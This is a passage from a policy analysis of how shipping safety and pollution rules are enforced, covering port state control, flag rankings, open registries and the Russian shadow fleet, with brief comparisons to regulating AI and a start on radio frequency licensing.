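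These cases do not contradict Mitchell's finding, since the ships had the equipment that the treaty required. They suggest that equipment rules work best when the equipment prevents pollution without the crew's cooperation, as separate ballast tanks do. Prosecutions don't show how many crews cheat, because they include only the crews that officials caught. In a report for the OECD, Crist (2003) estimated that illegal routine discharges released over eight times as much oil every year as the Exxon Valdez spill, one of the worst in American history.

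American prosecutors usually bring charges over false records of an oily water discharge rather than over the discharge itself. MARPOL requires the crew to record each transfer and discharge of oily water in an Oil Record Book. Presenting a false book in an American port is an offence even when the discharge was outside American jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that prosecutors took this approach against the operator of the Good Heart, a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier. Inspectors in port can therefore use the record book to investigate a violation that nobody saw.

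The penalties vary widely. The Good Heart's former chief engineer paid only $2,000. The chief engineer of another ship, the Donald, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for obstructing justice and keeping a false record book, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Engineer Sentenced to More Than a Year in Prison*. Companies pay much more. V.Ships Norway was fined $2 million and admitted that the record book of the tanker Swift Winchester left out discharges of oily waste, according to the department's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*.

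It is often hard to tell whether managers ashore knew what the crew was doing, but Professional Mariner's *$2 million fine levied for oil dumping; captain faces prison* reports that senior managers of the tanker PS Dream knew the captain had arranged to dump oily waste from a tank on deck. Seamen pumped the waste into the sea over three days in January 2023, on the way to New Orleans. The captain later received eight months in prison.

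Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the evidence included information from two whistleblowers aboard the ship and a video of the pumping. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the American law that implements MARPOL, encourages crew members to come forward by letting a court award them up to half of the fine. Such an award can far exceed years of a seaman's wages, so an officer who orders an illegal discharge has to worry that anyone who sees it might report it.

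## Port state control: inspection by the countries where ships call

The Coast Guard officers who found the hose aboard the ASL Singapore were carrying out port state control, in which a country inspects the foreign ships that enter its ports and detains the unsafe ones. In these inspections, officials whom the shipowner did not choose check the work of classification societies.

### The legal basis

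SOLAS and MARPOL let port states inspect and detain foreign ships, but inspectors must start with the ship's certificates. An inspector must accept a valid certificate unless there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship doesn't match it. If the mismatch is dangerous, the inspector must keep the ship in port. This detention isn't a punishment, and it ends once the owner has fixed the ship so that it can sail without endangering the people aboard or the sea.

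Article 219 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires port states to stop a ship from sailing if its poor condition threatens to cause pollution. Article 218 lets them prosecute a foreign ship for an illegal discharge on the high seas, which MARPOL had left to the flag state, but they have seldom done so. The United States never joined the convention, which helps explain why its prosecutors bring cases over false record books instead.

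### From the Amoco Cadiz to nine regional agreements

In 1978 a group of European maritime authorities agreed in The Hague to check foreign ships together. Their agreement dealt mainly with crews' living and working conditions, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, an account by the International Association of Ports and Harbors (IAPH). That March, as the agreement was about to take effect, the supertanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling some 220,000 tonnes of oil. After a public outcry, governments drafted a wider agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Authorities from fourteen countries signed it in January 1982 as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU.

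The memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty between states, so no parliament had to ratify it, and a committee of the authorities can amend it at its yearly meeting. The 46th amendment took effect in July 2025 (Paris MoU, *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*). The European Union later wrote the main commitments into a directive, which made them binding on its member states. The Paris MoU now has 27 authorities, including Canada's. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

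Other regions copied the arrangement, starting with Latin America in 1992 and Asia and the Pacific in 1993. There are now nine regional agreements, according to IMO's *Port State Control*, and the US Coast Guard runs a separate system. The Tokyo MoU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, is the busiest. Its members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, more than twice as many as the Paris members.

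Countries in a region can save work by sharing their inspection records. A ship may call at Rotterdam, Antwerp and Hamburg in one week, and with shared records only one of the three countries has to inspect it. Sharing also makes it harder for an owner to avoid a strict port by unloading at the next one along the coast.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose the Liberian-flagged tanker is on its way to Rotterdam again. A database run by the European Maritime Safety Agency already lists its risk profile, based on its type, age, flag, classification society, operating company and recent inspection record. Inspectors may board a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection and must board it after six. The limits are 10 and 12 months for a standard-risk ship, and 24 and 36 for a low-risk ship. A collision, or a pilot's report that something looks wrong, can bring the inspection forward.

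Each country must also carry out a "fair share" of the region's inspections every year (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC*, 2024). Without such quotas, a port could attract ships by leaving inspections to its neighbours.

The inspector who boards the tanker must have no commercial interest in the ship or the port, and must not work for an organisation that certifies ships. The inspector starts by checking the certificates and walking around the ship. An expired certificate, gaps in the oil record book or a crew that can't launch a lifeboat would give the inspector clear grounds for a more detailed inspection of the hull, equipment and working conditions. High-risk ships get a fuller inspection even without such grounds, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old.

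IMO publishes guidance for these inspections and normally revises it every two years. The version in force since 1 January 2026 keeps the same stages but puts more weight on what the crew can do. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) warns owners that inspectors will be much less tolerant of "paper compliance". An inspector may now detain a ship if the responsible officer doesn't know how to operate its long-range tracking system, or if the ship lacks the required energy-efficiency documents. The guidance also explains how to deal with weak security on board, where inspectors' authority to act was previously less clear.

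Inspectors in the Paris and Tokyo regions found good reason for the change in late 2025, when they ran a joint campaign on ballast water, which can carry invasive species from one sea to another. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right plans and certificates, but that the treatment equipment often didn't work properly or the crew didn't know the procedures.

Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 9,879 of the year's 16,474 inspections turned up at least one deficiency, and about 17% of all deficiencies concerned fire safety. Owners can correct most faults before departure or by an agreed date. Inspectors detained the ship in 688 inspections (4.18%) because the faults were clearly hazardous.

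A detained ship must stay in port until the owner removes the hazard, although it may sail to a repair yard if the port can't do the work. The owner pays for the inspection as well as the repairs, and the port keeps the ship until it receives payment or a guarantee. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), which reproduces the memorandum as it stood in 2018, gives owners a right of appeal, but an appeal doesn't lift the detention. An owner who claims compensation for an unjustified delay has to prove that the delay was unjustified.

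The port also notifies the flag state, and the classification society if its certificates are involved. Anyone can look up the result on the Paris MoU's website, including a charterer deciding whether to hire the ship.

Ships that are detained repeatedly can be banned from ports across the region. Under the 2018 text, this happens to a ship from a poorly ranked flag after its third detention in 36 months, or in 24 months if the flag has a middling rank. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third ban lasts at least 24 months, and the owner can end it only by meeting several conditions, such as having the ship under a well-ranked flag and a well-rated manager. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271*, the amended EU rules extend bans to ships from the best-ranked flags.

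Bans are rare. The Paris authorities imposed 19 in 2025 and 45 over three years. Thirty-three of the 45 followed multiple detentions, and 11 involved ships that were allowed to sail to a repair yard but never arrived.

### Ships whose flag state never joined

The rule of no more favourable treatment prevents an owner from escaping a treaty by registering the ship in a country that hasn't joined it. For example, the convention on ballast water in practice requires most large ships to install a treatment system. A flag state that hasn't joined the convention has no duty to make its owners install one, but a port state that has joined will still expect to find a working system aboard, whatever the ship's flag.

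The owner may even face closer scrutiny than its competitors. Inspectors normally rely on certificates issued under the treaty, and a state outside it can't issue them. The EU directive therefore generally requires a more detailed inspection of ships registered in those states. An owner can save the cost of the equipment only by keeping the ship away from every port that applies the convention, which becomes less practical as more large ports apply it.

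The Montreal Protocol's trade bans also put outsiders at a disadvantage, but they depended on the status or conduct of a company's country. A factory in a non-party could not gain the right to sell CFCs to members by keeping its own output low. Under the shipping rule, a shipowner who complies can trade freely even if the ship's flag state has not joined the treaty. The rule therefore gives governments less reason to join, but it is better at influencing companies directly.

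The rule applies only to treaties that the port state has accepted. The rule makes little difference for SOLAS, because almost every ship flies the flag of a party, but it matters more for newer conventions with fewer parties.

### How the Paris authorities rank flags

Every year the Paris MoU places flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors detained their ships in the previous three years. A flag needs at least 30 inspections to appear. The calculation assumes that 7% of inspections will end in detention, and then allows for chance:

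black-list limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

white-list limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is the expected detention rate of 0.07, and z is 1.645, a standard value for 95% confidence. A flag with 100 inspections is expected to have seven detentions. The part under the square root is 6.51, so the limits are 7 ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √6.51), or about 2.3 and 11.7. Two or fewer detentions put the flag on the white list, three to 11 on the grey list, and 12 or more on the black list.

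The current lists cover 2023 to 2025, with 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. These five flags show how the formula works.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Black-list limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 5 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 35 | Black |
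| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | Black |

Tunisia ranks above Saint Kitts and Nevis despite its higher detention rate, because five detentions in 31 inspections could more easily be bad luck. The black-list limit for Tunisia was slightly above five detentions, so a sixth would have put it on the list. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for Cameroon's record, because its flag would be on the black list even if the expected detention rate were 25%.

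The 7% assumption has become generous, since the average rate over these three years was about 4%. Panama is therefore on the white list even though inspectors detained its ships more often than average. The regional regimes were discussing whether to drop the coloured lists in 2017 (gCaptain, 2017), and the Paris MoU agreed a replacement in 2019. But the formula is still in use, and the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* says the present lists are valid until 6 July 2027.

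After that, a flag's detention rate will be compared with the overall average. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* gives the new method for recognised organisations and describes it as consistent with the one for flags. Performance is "high" if the detention rate is below average, "medium" if it is at or above average but less than twice the average, and "low" if it is at least twice the average. On the 2023–2025 figures, Panama and Liberia, whose ships account for about a quarter of all inspections in the region, would both drop to medium. A drawback of comparing flags with an average is that a flag can improve its ships and gain nothing if everyone else improves as much.

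The Paris MoU also ranks classification societies, which gives an outside measure of the surveyors shipowners pay. Over the same three years, inspectors attributed 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections to failures by DNV, one of the largest societies, and 11 in 273 to failures by the Bulgarian Register of Shipping. Until now, inspectors have had to judge whether the society was responsible for each fault. Under the new method, a serious fault will count against whichever society issued the relevant certificate. This leaves less room for dispute but may sometimes blame a society for a crew's neglect.

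### What a poor rank costs an owner

A flag's rank affects all its ships, including well-kept ones. A ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been through an IMO audit. Over six years a low-risk ship may face two or three routine inspections, while a high-risk ship faces about 12. Each inspection takes up the crew's time in port and could lead to detention. A ship under a black-list flag can also be banned for detentions spread over a longer period.

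Charterers and insurers can also use the rankings when deciding which ships to accept and at what price. The *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025 2026* (2026), an industry guide, urges owners to check that a flag state "has sufficient substance before using it" and to press their own flag for improvements. A register that wants good customers therefore has a reason to turn bad ships away. Panama has little room for error, since 32 more detentions from the same number of inspections would have removed it from the white list.

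The system can be hard on small registers. A flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years, such as Switzerland, can't be on the white list, so its ships can't be rated low risk, however good they are. An owner can also respond to a poor rank by changing flags without repairing anything.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

Inspectors look for dangerous ships, so inspected ships might well have more accidents than uninspected ones even if every inspection made the ship somewhat safer. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore be misleading.

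Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, avoided part of this problem by following ships from one inspection to the next. They used 4,080 inspections by the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001, and took account of ship characteristics such as age, type and flag. After an inspection, the number of deficiencies reported at the next one was 63% lower.

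This is a large effect, but probably an overestimate of what the inspections achieved. A ship with an unusually long list of faults one year will tend to have a shorter list the next, even if the owner does nothing out of the ordinary. The worst ships may also have stopped calling at Swedish ports, which would leave them out of the second set of results. An owner who expects the inspector back may repair the items on the last report and neglect the rest.

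Accidents are a better test because they don't depend on what an inspector chooses to write down. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections on the probability of casualty*, combined inspection records from several regions with accident records to estimate how the chance of an accident varied with a ship's characteristics and inspections. They found that an inspection could reduce the probability of a very serious casualty, such as the loss of the ship, by about 5%. If a ship had a 0.2% chance of such an accident in a year, one inspection would lower it to 0.19%, preventing one such accident for every 10,000 ships inspected.

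Inspections may still be worth the money, because a lost ship is so expensive. In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) studied half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, including inspections by American and Australian authorities. They estimated the average benefit of a port state inspection at $70,000 to $190,000, and the median at $20,000 to $45,000. The much higher average suggests that a minority of risky ships accounts for much of the benefit, which supports choosing ships by risk rather than inspecting a fixed share.

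Neither accident study fully removes the selection problem. Inspectors may notice signs of danger that no database records, which would make inspections look less useful than they are. Some owners may improve their ships for other reasons, such as pressure from oil companies, which would make inspections look more useful than they are. The evidence is good enough to conclude that inspections help, but not to be confident about how much.

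The regions' own statistics are less informative. The Tokyo MoU takes the fall in accidents in its region, and the strong correlation between accidents and the detention rate, as proof that it is effective. But newer ships and better navigation equipment could have reduced both accidents and detentions. A rising detention rate is also hard to interpret. In the Paris region it rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025. The ships may have got worse, or the inspectors may have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board. The Paris MoU looked for a particular type of fault behind the increase and didn't find one.

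### Differences between inspectors and between ports

Detention rates vary widely between regions. The Black Sea authorities detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. That is more than double the Paris rate, but it doesn't show that Black Sea inspectors are stricter, because the ships that trade there may be older.

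Comparing the same flag's detention rates in two regions helps only a little in judging whether one region is stricter. In the Paris region, inspectors detained Sierra Leone's ships in 5.8% of inspections over three years and Belize's in 13.5%. The Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List 2025* shows the opposite order, with 13.6% for Sierra Leone and 9.5% for Belize. If one region were generally stricter, both flags would have higher rates there, so each flag seems to have different ships in the two regions.

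But some of the variation does come from the inspectors. *A global view on port state control* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) analysed more than 180,000 inspections and found that differences in detention between regimes had more to do with the port state and its treatment of deficiencies than with the ships' age, size or flag. Graziano and colleagues (2018) found that results in EU ports also varied with the number of inspectors on board and their professional background. For example, a former ship's engineer may go straight to the engine room, while a former captain may spend longer on the bridge.

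According to DNV's *IMO III 11*, an IMO sub-committee discussed the uneven treatment of safety-management faults but left the procedures unchanged, and encouraged the regions to review their own practice and train their staff. IMO has since started work on inspectors' qualifications, and Bureau Veritas expects that work to inform the next revision of the guidance, due in December 2027.

Owners can take advantage of the differences by using "ports of convenience", where inspections are rare or lenient. A port that depends on shipping for jobs has a reason to be lenient, and the Paris memorandum mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Shared records, inspection quotas and region-wide bans make it harder to use ports of convenience within a region. The cargo's destination also limits the choice of port, since oil for a refinery in Rotterdam has to be unloaded somewhere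 near Rotterdam.

These safeguards are weaker between regions. A ship banned from Europe can keep trading in a region that has not banned it, so part of the improvement in European ports may come from substandard ships moving elsewhere. The 2017 meeting that discussed the coloured lists also suggested a single list of underperforming ships for all regions. Inspectors can do nothing about a ship that passes their coast without calling at a port, as many shadow-fleet tankers now do.

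### When a port sets its own standards

Almost everything described so far involves enforcing rules that governments agreed at IMO or the International Labour Organization, but a port state can also set stricter rules of its own as a condition of entry. Ryngaert and Ringbom explain that international agreements usually leave this power intact unless they expressly remove it. The Law of the Sea Convention requires states to publicise any pollution rules they impose on visiting ships, to act in good faith and not to abuse their rights, but it has few other provisions on what a port may demand.

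The best-known example is the double hull. In the 1970s, the United States failed to get other countries to agree to require double hulls. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required them in 1990 for new tankers using American ports, with older ones to follow in stages. IMO added double hulls to MARPOL in 1992. In October 2003, after the Prestige sank, the EU closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, and IMO adopted comparable limits that December.

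In both cases, a large economy adopted the stricter standard first and most other countries followed. This was probably because owners who already had to meet the standard had less reason to oppose it, and other governments didn't want the rejected tankers on their own coasts. A small port would have had much less influence, since owners could have sent their ships elsewhere. This is also why market access appeals to people who want one large economy to set rules for AI.

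A country that sets its own shipping rules creates problems that it would avoid by enforcing a common standard. If two major ports required different hull designs, no tanker could serve both. Owners accept inspections partly because one set of certificates works almost everywhere. Unilateral rules are also easier to challenge as disguised protection for local industry, whereas a country enforcing an IMO rule can point out that the ship's flag state probably agreed to it.

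The EU has gone further with climate rules that cover what a ship does long before it arrives. Since 2024, large ships have had to take part in the EU's carbon market, which at the full rate charges them for half of their emissions on a voyage between an EU port and one outside the EU. A company whose ship sails from Singapore to Rotterdam therefore owes allowances for fuel burned in the Indian Ocean. If the company fails to hand them over for two years running, EU ports can turn its ships away.

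## Choosing a lenient flag, or none: open registries and the shadow fleet

A Greek shipowner can put a tanker under Liberia's flag without living in Liberia, hiring a Liberian crew or ever sending the ship there. Liberia runs an open registry, which accepts owners with no real connection to the country. The flag state issues the ship's certificates and has jurisdiction over it at sea, so owners can choose a regulator through their choice of flag.

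### Why owners can choose, and what registries earn

The Law of the Sea Convention lets each state decide which ships to register. It also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the flag state, but it doesn't define the link or specify what follows if there is none. Guinea tested this rule after seizing the tanker Saiga in 1997. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Guinea argued that it could ignore the flag because the flag state had no authority over the ship's owner or operator.

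ITLOS rejected the argument (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025, *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*). The tribunal held that the link is meant to help the flag state control its ships, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate.

At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, in Panama 350 million and in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). These were about 18%, 14% and 13% of the world fleet's capacity of 2.5 billion tons. Greek companies owned more capacity than those of any other country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

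Registries earn money from registration fees and yearly charges, which usually depend on a ship's size. These sums can be small for a government. The Liberia Revenue Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes maritime revenue in a group of taxes that raised $74.5 million, out of domestic revenue of $847.1 million. Maritime revenue therefore made up less than 9% of the total, in a year when it fell 30% short of its target. The Cook Islands expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks would barely cover the legal fees if another state sued.

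Private companies run many of these registries. A Delaware company called LISCR manages Liberia's, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026). A company that makes its money from registrations may gain more from registering a doubtful ship than the government whose flag the ship flies.

### A race to the bottom, or to the middle

After the Second World War, shipowners moved their ships to the registries of Panama, Liberia and Honduras to get lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions feared that safety and working conditions would suffer. Their concern fits what economists call a race to the bottom. A state that tightens its rules loses ships and fees to a more lenient one, so every state has a reason to relax its rules or to avoid improving them. If nothing opposes this pressure, standards fall towards the lowest that any registry offers.

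Some large open registries still have good inspection records. Liberia and Panama, for example, are both on the Paris MoU's white list. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one possible weakness out of 19. The table comes from a shipowners' association whose members use these flags, but it draws on port inspections and treaty ratifications that the association doesn't control. The Marshall Islands has qualified for 22 years running for a US Coast Guard programme that rewards flags with good safety records, according to a registry statement in India Shipping News' *Republic of the Marshall Islands achieves 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP 21* (2026).

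In *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre explains this by comparing what owners save under a lenient flag with what they lose if ports detain their ships or unions refuse to handle them. If the losses exceed the savings, owners want a flag with a better reputation, and registries have to raise their standards to keep them. Traditional maritime states have meanwhile lowered theirs somewhat by opening second registers with looser rules, so DeSombre describes a race to the middle. Norway, for example, opened a second register in 1987 that let owners hire foreign crews at lower wages.

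Panama's recent conduct supports her argument, because it gave up ships that a registry concerned only with its size would have kept. It removed tankers that carried sanctioned oil and set age limits for new registrations while, according to Lloyd's List, its flag was on the Paris grey list. Panama has since returned to the white list after screening ships more strictly, and The Maritime Executive puts the resulting loss at about 5% of its tonnage.

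American pressure may have contributed. In May 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry into open registries. According to Global Financial Integrity, the commission can charge foreign ships up to $1 million per voyage or limit their visits to American ports. But this pressure also works through the threat of exclusion, so it fits DeSombre's explanation.

Her argument is weaker for the ships that Panama removed. An owner who loses a respectable flag can scrap the ship, improve it or find another registry. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho describes smaller registries taking the business that the large ones turned away. Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry in 2018. By 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage, because of tankers carrying sanctioned oil. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, but its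 operations appeared unchanged that autumn.

### How the shadow fleet hides

The shadow fleet carries sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, mainly in older tankers with obscure owners. It grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries and the EU barred their shipping companies and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a price cap. Sellers who wanted a higher price needed ships and insurance from elsewhere.

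Many of these tankers change flags often. The Dashan was registered in Gabon and then Comoros before it began flying a false flag, according to The Maritime Executive's *Third Shadow-Fleet Tanker Hit by Suspected Ukrainian Drone-Boat Attack* (2025). A ship flies a false flag when it claims the flag of a state that never registered it. The owner may have forged the papers or bought them from a fraudulent registry, which pretends to act for a government. Such a ship has no nationality, and no flag state oversees its surveys.

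The tanker Midag went from Panama's registry, one of the world's largest, to a false flag within a few months. In May 2026, under the name Midas and Panama's flag, it called at the Russian oil terminal of Kozmino. The United States sanctioned it later that month for carrying Iranian oil. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that a shipping database has listed it since July as falsely claiming the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe. Its name and registered owner also changed, but journalists could still trace it through its IMO number, which stays with a hull for life.

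Tankers also hide their positions. SOLAS requires large ships to broadcast their identity and location by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The captain may switch it off only for the ship's safety and must record doing so. But a crew might switch it off to conceal a visit to a Russian or Iranian terminal, or send false signals that place the ship elsewhere. Ian Ralby, a maritime security specialist writing in Diplomatic Courier in May 2026, thinks coastal states could board suspicious ships in their waters if their own law made this an offence. He points out that many states have never done so, or punish the offence too lightly to make a boarding worthwhile.

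Insurance is often doubtful too. The database that recorded the Midag's false flag listed no liability insurer for the ship. If such a tanker spilled its cargo, the insurer might not exist or might be unable to pay, and the registered owner might be a company with no assets except the damaged ship. In many countries, victims could claim from an international fund financed by oil importers, so companies that had nothing to do with the voyage would pay instead of the owner.

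### How many ships

Estimates of the fleet's size vary because they count different things. The EU had sanctioned 444 ships by October 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót* (2025), a Hungarian news report. By July 2026 the total was nearly 700, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*. The increase may reflect faster listing rather than a larger fleet, since all 27 EU governments have to agree to each addition. The Ukrainian government's own register listed 1,404 vessels in May 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says* (2026).

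Both of those counts concern Russia. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the fleet serving Russia, Iran and Venezuela has about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's total. Ralby's figure is around 1,500 sanctioned vessels that sail without AIS or otherwise avoid detection. These numbers are not successive measurements of one fleet.

### Breaking sanctions and breaking safety rules

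A tanker can breach sanctions without breaching SOLAS or MARPOL. EU, British and US sanctions bind the companies and people under their jurisdiction, but they don't oblige India or China to refuse Russian oil. UN Security Council sanctions would bind every UN member, but Russia can veto any against itself. A sound, insured and properly registered tanker that carries Russian crude to India may therefore break none of the shipping conventions, even if it is on the EU's sanctions list.

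Switching off AIS to hide a cargo, by contrast, breaches SOLAS whatever the cargo is. IMO's definition of the shadow fleet covers ships that operate illegally to avoid sanctions, safety or environmental rules, or insurance costs. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho warns against treating every sanctioned ship as part of the shadow fleet, because the law of the sea deals with how flag states control their ships, and sanctions are a separate matter.

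Sanctions and safety rules can also work against each other. EU sanctions bar a listed tanker from EU ports, so inspectors there can no longer examine it. The owner also loses access to European insurers and other services that might have kept the ship in better condition. To put pressure on Russia's oil trade, Western governments gave up some of their ability to enforce safety rules.

### Boardings and registry removals

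On the high seas, a warship can't normally stop a foreign merchant ship, but Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows it to board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. European governments have increasingly relied on this exception. They have also pressed flag states to strike tankers off their registers, which can leave the ships stateless and therefore open to boarding.

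Britain used this approach in June 2026, when Royal Marines boarded the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. Cameroon had just removed the Smyrtos and about 35 other vessels from its register after European diplomatic pressure. Morgan (2026) reports in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* that the tanker had loaded an estimated 101,400 tonnes of crude at the Russian port of Ust-Luga. The British authorities held the ship off the south coast of England while they investigated.

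Other tankers soon continued their voyages. France stopped the Boracay in September 2025 and took it to Saint-Nazaire, but it sailed again within a week, apparently bound for India. French prosecutors charged only the captain, for refusing to obey orders. Soldiers on an EU mission boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean in November 2026, confirmed that its flag was false and let it continue. In December, Spanish commandos found that the Soufia 1, an empty tanker in the Arabian Sea, had no flag, and they let it go too. The EU had sanctioned that ship almost two years earlier (PortNews, *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding*, 2026), and the United States and Britain had followed within five months.

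Governments let ships go partly because it's unclear what the right to board allows them to do next. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes that any state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship, but experts consulted by The Insider say that European countries have limited authority to detain or confiscate one. A government that keeps a tanker also has to pay for its upkeep and decide what to do with the oil and the crew.

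Some seizures do last longer or cost the owner money. France released one tanker in February 2026 only after receiving a penalty of several million euros. Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that European countries seized more than a dozen suspected tankers during 2026. That is still few compared with the traffic. French authorities estimated in 2025 that 10 to 15 shadow-fleet ships passed Brittany every day. The Polish Institute of International Affairs found that Western navies boarded about one suspected ship a month. At that rate, fewer than 2% of a fleet of 700 would be boarded in a year.

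A valid registration still makes it much harder for other states to act against a ship. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a state that knowingly shelters the shadow fleet should lose its exclusive jurisdiction over its ships, so that other states could act against them while accepting that their registration is valid. He finds a precedent in 1826, when Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not control them. The Saiga judgment is an obstacle to this proposal, and governments might accuse a flag state of bad faith simply because they disliked the cargo. He therefore recommends that they contact the flag state first and collect clear evidence that it is unwilling to act.

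IMO is preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly to combat fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes them as non-mandatory. The guidelines may help a registry detect false papers if it wants to, but one that profits from the shadow fleet can ignore them.

### When another market will take the ship

Port state control depends on an owner losing more from being shut out of ports than it would spend on meeting their standards. Suppose a tanker could earn $10 million a year with access to every port, and compliance costs $2 million. If ports that don't check ships would bring in only $5 million, the owner does better to comply and keep $8 million. If sanctioned cargoes raise the income from those ports to $9 million, the owner does better not to comply. Enforcement at the point of market entry therefore weakens when ships have a large enough alternative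 market, which would also matter for AI if developers could relocate.

The shadow fleet has such a market. Morgan estimates that more than 700 vessels carry roughly 75% of Russia's sanctioned crude exports to Asia, the Middle East and beyond. Oil tankers suit this trade especially well because one loading terminal and one refinery can keep a ship busy. A container ship that serves many ports on one route would find it harder to avoid the strict ones.

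India and China are parties to SOLAS and MARPOL, so they could detain an unsafe tanker without adopting anyone's sanctions. But a country that buys discounted oil has a reason not to delay its delivery, much as oil-exporting countries in the 1970s had little reason to hold up their customers' tankers. Russia, where the voyages begin, has even more reason to let the ships sail.

Exclusion can still raise costs for ships that have other options. The Midag spent most of mid-July to late October 2026 off Sri Lanka, and a tanker that waits for three months earns little unless someone is paying to store oil in it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies reports that Russia has put armed guards on some tankers and rerouted others, both of which cost money. Sanctions lists and registry removals also help navies identify which ships to check. A ship that has to invent a flag loses the legal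 protection a real one would provide.

These costs can serve the purpose of the sanctions even if the oil still reaches a buyer. If owners demand higher freight rates to cover the risk, Russia may keep less from each barrel. But higher rates may keep old tankers in service that would otherwise be scrapped, and an owner who might lose a ship to seizure has less reason to buy a new one. Allianz has linked the shadow fleet to more than 50 incidents, and the countries whose coasts the tankers pass bear much of the risk from such incidents even though they don't receive the oil.

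## How private telecom operators obtain radio rights through their governments

A satellite operator that ignores other operators' frequencies may lose its own service, whereas a tanker that breaks safety rules can still deliver its oil. When two transmitters use the same frequency in the same area, a receiver may be unable to make out either signal. Suppose two operators could each earn $50 million a year on separate channels, but nothing if they both used the same one. Neither would gain by moving onto the other's channel, so both benefit from the record the ITU keeps of who uses which frequencies.

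Self-interest doesn't resolve every conflict between operators, though. Both may want the better channel, and interference often affects one much more than the other. A powerful transmitter can drown out a weak one and receive very little interference in return, so the owner of the weak one needs a rule that the other has to follow.

### What governments have to do

Article 6 of the ITU's Constitution, its founding treaty, requires member states to follow the radio rules at their own stations. They must also take the steps needed to make the operators they authorise follow those rules, if those operators provide international services or could cause harmful interference abroad.

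Harmful interference is interference that endangers a safety service, such as the radio signals that guide aircraft, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service that follows the Radio Regulations. Minor interference, such as a faint crackle, doesn't count, and an operator that breaks the rules can't claim protection for its own signal. Article 45 of the Constitution forbids all stations to cause harmful interference to other countries' services, although military installations are partly exempt.

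Article 18 of the Radio Regulations requires a private transmitter to have a licence from the government "of the country to which the station in question is subject". A satellite internet company therefore needs one government's licence for its satellites and permission from every country where its customers' dishes transmit.

In April 2026, the American company AST SpaceMobile, which connects satellites to ordinary phones, needed permission from both the US government and foreign governments to use an amateur radio band. ARRL's *FCC Approves Limited Emergency Use of 70 cm Band by AST SpaceMobile* (2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let the company use five narrow channels in the band to control its satellites in emergencies, but only outside the United States and only with five named ground stations. Each station's host country must separately approve the link.

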